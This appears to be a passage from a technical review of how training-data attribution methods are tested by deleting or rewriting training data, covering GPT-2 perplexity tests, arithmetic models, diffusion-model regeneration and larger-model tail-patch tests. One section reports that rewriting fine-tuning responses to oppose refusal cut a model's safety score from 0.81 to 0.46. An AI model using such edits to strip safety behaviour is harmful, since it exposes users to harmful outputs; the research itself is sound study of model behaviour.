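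The group test used the full corpus of 232,585 blocks of 512 tokens. For each of ten validation passages, the experimenters deleted either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored blocks and retrained with three seeds. With two methods and four removal sizes, this took 480 training runs. The table gives the average change in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from models trained on the full corpus.

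| Blocks deleted | Highest-scored, LoRIF | Highest-scored, LoGRA | Lowest-scored, LoRIF | Lowest-scored, LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (0.06%) | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

The test did not include a comparison with removing blocks at random. The runs used three epochs and batches of eight, so deleting 25% of the blocks shortens training from about 87,000 steps to 65,000. Some of the 13-point rise must come from the shorter training, and the paper acknowledges that its comparisons with the full data include this effect. Deleting 128 blocks shortens training by only 48 steps, so most of the 0.87 probably comes from which blocks were missing.

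Deleting the lowest-scored blocks lowered perplexity, even though the model had less data and fewer training steps. Those reductions should raise perplexity, so they can't explain the improvement. The result also shows that the method can find training text that makes a passage harder to predict, which tests that delete only the top of a ranking can't show. The top and bottom deletions are the same size, so each is a control for the other, and at 25% their results differ by about 17 points. Only deleting an equal number of randomly chosen blocks would show how much of that gap comes from finding helpful text and how much from finding harmful text.

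The two methods are hard to tell apart. For the highest-scored blocks, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero only when 25% were deleted, and there LoRIF led by 0.40 points, or 3% of the total effect. For the lowest-scored blocks, it excluded zero at the three larger deletion sizes, always in LoRIF's favour. With only ten passages, the uncertainty is large. Perplexity also gives more weight to hard passages. A 0.1 rise in loss raises perplexity from 20 to 22.1 for one passage and from 100 to 110.5 for another, so one or two hard passages can dominate an average over ten.

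### Deleting or rewriting fine-tuning examples

For both GPT-2 methods, the two ends of the ranking had clearly different effects. The results are weaker when the target is a general behaviour of an already pretrained model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. It tested four open language models of one to seven billion parameters during supervised fine-tuning, when a pretrained model learns from example instructions and responses.

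They first wrote 300 unanswerable questions with responses that decline to answer, and used influence functions to score each fine-tuning example by how much it raised the probability of those responses. They then took the 2.5% of examples with the highest scores or the 2.5% with the lowest, and either deleted them or doubled their weight in the loss. They did the same with random sets of the same size. Every run started from the same pretrained model and used the same data order. They then measured how often the fine-tuned model abstained on new unanswerable questions.

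Deleting the highest-scored examples should make a model abstain less, and deleting the lowest-scored should make it abstain more, but neither happened reliably. The effects were unstable during training, were not consistently larger than in the controls, and sometimes went the wrong way. Other weights did not produce a steady relation between weight and effect. Luo and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found little advantage over random selection in language models.

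They then kept the selected examples but rewrote the responses, either as abstentions or as direct answers. Rewriting them as abstentions raised the abstention rate and rewriting them as direct answers lowered it, in both cases by more than rewriting random examples did. The effect of rewriting the highest-scored examples was often large early in training and later faded, while the effect of rewriting the lowest-scored ones could keep growing.

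The last experiment studied refusal of harmful requests instead of abstention, using the seven-billion-parameter model. The table shows scores averaged over the five benchmarks of harmful requests. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, and the unmodified fine-tuned model scores 0.81.

| Change to the chosen examples | Highest-scored | Lowest-scored | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
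| Weight doubled | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Response rewritten as a refusal | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Response rewritten to oppose refusal | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Deleting the highest-scored examples lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.79, but random deletion lowered it more. A gap of 0.02 may well be noise, but there is no sign here that the influence scores found the examples behind the refusals.

Deletion may do so little because the model learned to refuse harmful requests before fine-tuning, because the other 97.5% of the examples teach the same thing, or because the scores are poor. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

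Rewriting an example has more effect than deleting it because, like relabelling an image, it trains the model toward a different output. Most of the effect doesn't depend on the scores, since rewriting random examples against refusal lowered the average by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the highest-scored ones. Rewriting them as refusals also made the model worse on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests, where its score fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

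As with relabelling a query's neighbours on CIFAR-10, the larger effect of rewriting the selected examples doesn't show that their original responses produced the behaviour. Luo and colleagues don't claim that it does, and use the influence scores only to choose which examples to edit. That may be enough for someone who wants to change a model, but the relevant results for finding out which data led to a behaviour are from deletion, and they are negative.

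### Effects that shrink as the model learns

Because the effects in those runs changed, it is unclear when to measure them. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, single sums, procedures written in words, and short code traces. The models were trained on problems that required multiplying and then adding, and tested on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying.

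The scores for the training blocks came from MAGIC, which differentiates through the training run. Over the full run of the smaller model, the calculation overflowed and left 44.7% of the scores without a finite value. Clipping the running gradient kept the scores finite, but their linear datamodeling score (LDS) against retrained models was only 0.17 to 0.22, which is close to chance with 12 subsets. Over four windows of 100 steps in the larger model, each starting from a saved checkpoint, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. A removal test that restarts from a checkpoint and covers 100 steps can therefore agree closely with the scores even though the same kind of method fails over a whole run.

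Restarting late in training also changes the size of the effects. Lee and colleagues found that as the loss on the test problems fell, the absolute effect of each block shrank, while its effect relative to the loss at that stage grew and then levelled off. For example, a rise of 0.01 is 1% of a loss of 1.0 but 10% of a loss of 0.1. A comparison of two removals should measure them at the same stage, or report both the absolute and the relative change.

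Loss was still a more sensitive measure than the number of problems solved. In the smaller model, the scores predicted changes in loss with an LDS between 0.61 and 0.93 in short windows before, during and after the model acquired the skill. The number of problems it solved hardly changed over the same windows.

Their rankings of individual blocks were nearly uncorrelated between runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimizer, with rank correlations of at most 0.09. A removal test with fresh seeds would therefore probably reject a ranking that is accurate for one particular model. However, the formats that contained many of the most influential blocks were the same from run to run, which is a reason to delete whole formats.

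They did this in a separate experiment, starting from the point where the larger model had begun to solve a few problems. They deleted 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained for eight epochs, with three seeds per arm. The control deleted 3,200 random blocks and trained for the same number of steps.

| Deleted | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
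| Single sums | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |
| Web text | 163 |

This control matches the deletions in size and training time, but not in the balance of the data. Deleting web text raises the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57%, so Lee and colleagues treat the gain of 15 problems as confounded. The other rows have the same confound. Each arithmetic format makes up an eighth of the data, so deleting one lowers the arithmetic share to 43%. If lowering the share by 7 points loses as many problems as raising it by 7 points gains, the lower share alone would account for about 15 of the problems lost in each row. That would explain the whole drop for code traces and for procedures in words, and most of the 22 problems lost without single sums.

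The collapse after removing the worked examples is far too large for this explanation, but the test problems use the worked-example format, so the model may have lost the ability to recognise the format as well as the ability to calculate. A control that deletes the same number of blocks from all four arithmetic formats would hold the share constant, and testing on a second format would help distinguish the two losses.

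### Generating the same image again

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Two such models trained on different random parts of a dataset tend to turn the same noise into very similar images. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* uses this property to test attribution methods. The experimenters generate an image, delete the training images that an attribution method ranks highest for it, retrain from scratch, and generate again from the same noise. If the deleted images mattered, the new image should look different.

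Loss is a less direct measure for these models. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* argues that a change in loss need not mean a change in the generated image. Its method instead estimates how much deleting a training example would change the model's denoising output at noisy versions of the query. The paper also evaluates methods by retraining, using the same three image datasets as the unlearning paper.

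A regenerated image differs somewhat from the original even after a random deletion, so regeneration needs a control, just as loss does. In a CIFAR-10 example from the unlearning paper, structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was mostly between 0.8 and 1 after random removal. The paper therefore compares two sets of regenerated images, one made after deleting the training images a method chose and one made after deleting random training images. It summarises the comparison with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that an image from the method's set has changed more than an image from the random set. An AUC of 0.5 means the method does no better than chance, and 1 means every image in its set changed more than every image in the random set.

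The experimenters measured similarity with SSIM, which compares local image structure; SSCD, a network trained to detect copies; LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference; and CLIP embeddings. Their own method, MUCS, fine-tunes the model to forget the generated image, then scores each training image by how much the model's loss on it changes. D-TRAK and DAS are influence methods adapted to diffusion models, AbU is an earlier unlearning method, and Forward-INF is the method of Ko and colleagues. The table gives the AUC averaged over the four measures.

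| Ranking | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class or similar caption | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| CLIP image similarity | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DINO image similarity | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| D-TRAK | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| DAS | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Forward-INF | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| AbU | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| MUCS | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

On CIFAR-10 and ArtBench10, a collection of artworks in ten classes, the first ranking uses only each image's class. It therefore works much like removing random images from the same class, and its AUC of about 0.55 suggests that shrinking a class explains little of the better methods' performance.

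MUCS leads by a wide margin on CIFAR-10 but by much less on COCO, where ranking by visual similarity does nearly as well. Combining the rankings of MUCS, CLIP, DINO and the captions raised the COCO figure to 0.80 but lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 0.71. Visual similarity seems to help only where MUCS is weak.

How the methods rank also depends on the similarity measure. On COCO, when the change was measured with CLIP embeddings, CLIP and DINO rankings each scored about 0.77 and MUCS scored 0.72. Selecting images with CLIP and then judging the result with CLIP is somewhat circular, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because DINO is a different network and did just as well. Perhaps deleting images with similar content changes what the new image shows, and CLIP embeddings capture that change better than the other measures do.

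### Twenty queries in one retraining

Retraining a diffusion model for every generated image would take too long, so the unlearning paper tests 20 images at a time. For each image, the experimenters list the 2% of the training set that a method ranks highest. They delete all 20 lists, up to 40% of the data, then retrain one model and use it to regenerate all 20 images. Doing this six times covers 120 images per method. For eight methods and the random control, this takes 54 retrained models instead of the 1,080 needed to test each image separately.

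The saving has a price, because each image now loses much more than its own list. If the 20 lists were independent random draws, together they would cover

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

of the training set, and only a sixteenth of the deleted images would belong to the list of any one query. The random control accounts for the loss of that much data in general. It can't account for lists that affect each other's images. If two of the 20 generated images show horses, deleting the list for one may well change the other, and the method gets credit for both changes.

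A method could also do well by always choosing images that matter to the model as a whole. The paper checks for this by measuring how much the lists for different queries overlap. Two random lists share 2% of their images. The overlap was between 2.7% and 4.2% for MUCS and below 7% for most other methods, so these methods are unlikely to be relying on a single set of images that matter for every query. But two lists can have no images in common and still come from the same dense part of the dataset, so a low overlap doesn't rule out the possibility that removing the images damages the model in general.

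AbU is the exception. Its lists overlap by 32% on CIFAR-10, so it deletes less data in total than the control. Even if the shared images were the same in all 20 lists and the rest never repeated, the lists would cover at most 28% of the data, against about 33% for random removal. AbU's low AUC therefore comes from a comparison with a larger deletion, which makes its ranking look somewhat worse than it is, though the ranking may still be poor.

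The 120 images also come from only six retrained models per method. Images from one model share whatever was unusual about its training, so they are not independent observations. The paper's significance test compares the two sets of images as if they were independent, which probably makes differences between methods look more certain than they are.

The experimenters could add a control without training another model. They could generate another 20 images from different noise, leave the lists for those images in the training set, and have the retrained model regenerate these images too. The change in these images would measure how much the deletions damage images they did not target. Subtracting it from the change in each targeted image would give an estimate of each list's effect on its own query, apart from the spillover between similar queries.

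GUDA attributes a generated image to groups of training images. If the groups are fixed in advance, a test can delete whole groups without pooling the deletions for different queries. The test shows which group mattered, but not which images in it.

Pooling also requires removing many examples to produce a visible change. On CIFAR-10, 2% of the training set is 1,000 images per query, four times the number that flipped half of the classifier's predictions in Ilyas and colleagues' test. If the generated image changes after such a large deletion, that is evidence about the ranking, but it doesn't show that the image depended on a small set of training examples.

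### Beyond a few hundred million parameters

In these experiments, the largest model retrained from scratch after a deletion was the COCO image generator, with 146 million parameters. The removal tests on the 152-million-parameter arithmetic model restarted from saved checkpoints. Luo and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model by repeating only the fine-tuning, which leaves the pretraining data in place. At seven and 70 billion parameters, *LoRIF* replaces retraining with a *tail-patch* test. It takes the training examples that a method ranks highest for a query, trains the finished model on them for one more step, and measures how much the probability of the query's text rises. On the seven-billion-parameter model, the rise was 0.99% for LoRIF, 0.55% for LoGRA and 0.14% for similarity between the model's internal representations. Because the test adds examples instead of deleting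 them, it can't show whether the model would have behaved differently without them. A redundant example can still raise the probability when the model sees it once more. On GPT-2-small, tail-patch scores rose in line with the LDS across the gradient methods, which gives some support for using them on larger models, but representation similarity was far from that trend. The step size also affects the results, and the experimenters chose it by hand for each large model because the original training settings assume far larger batches than they could run.
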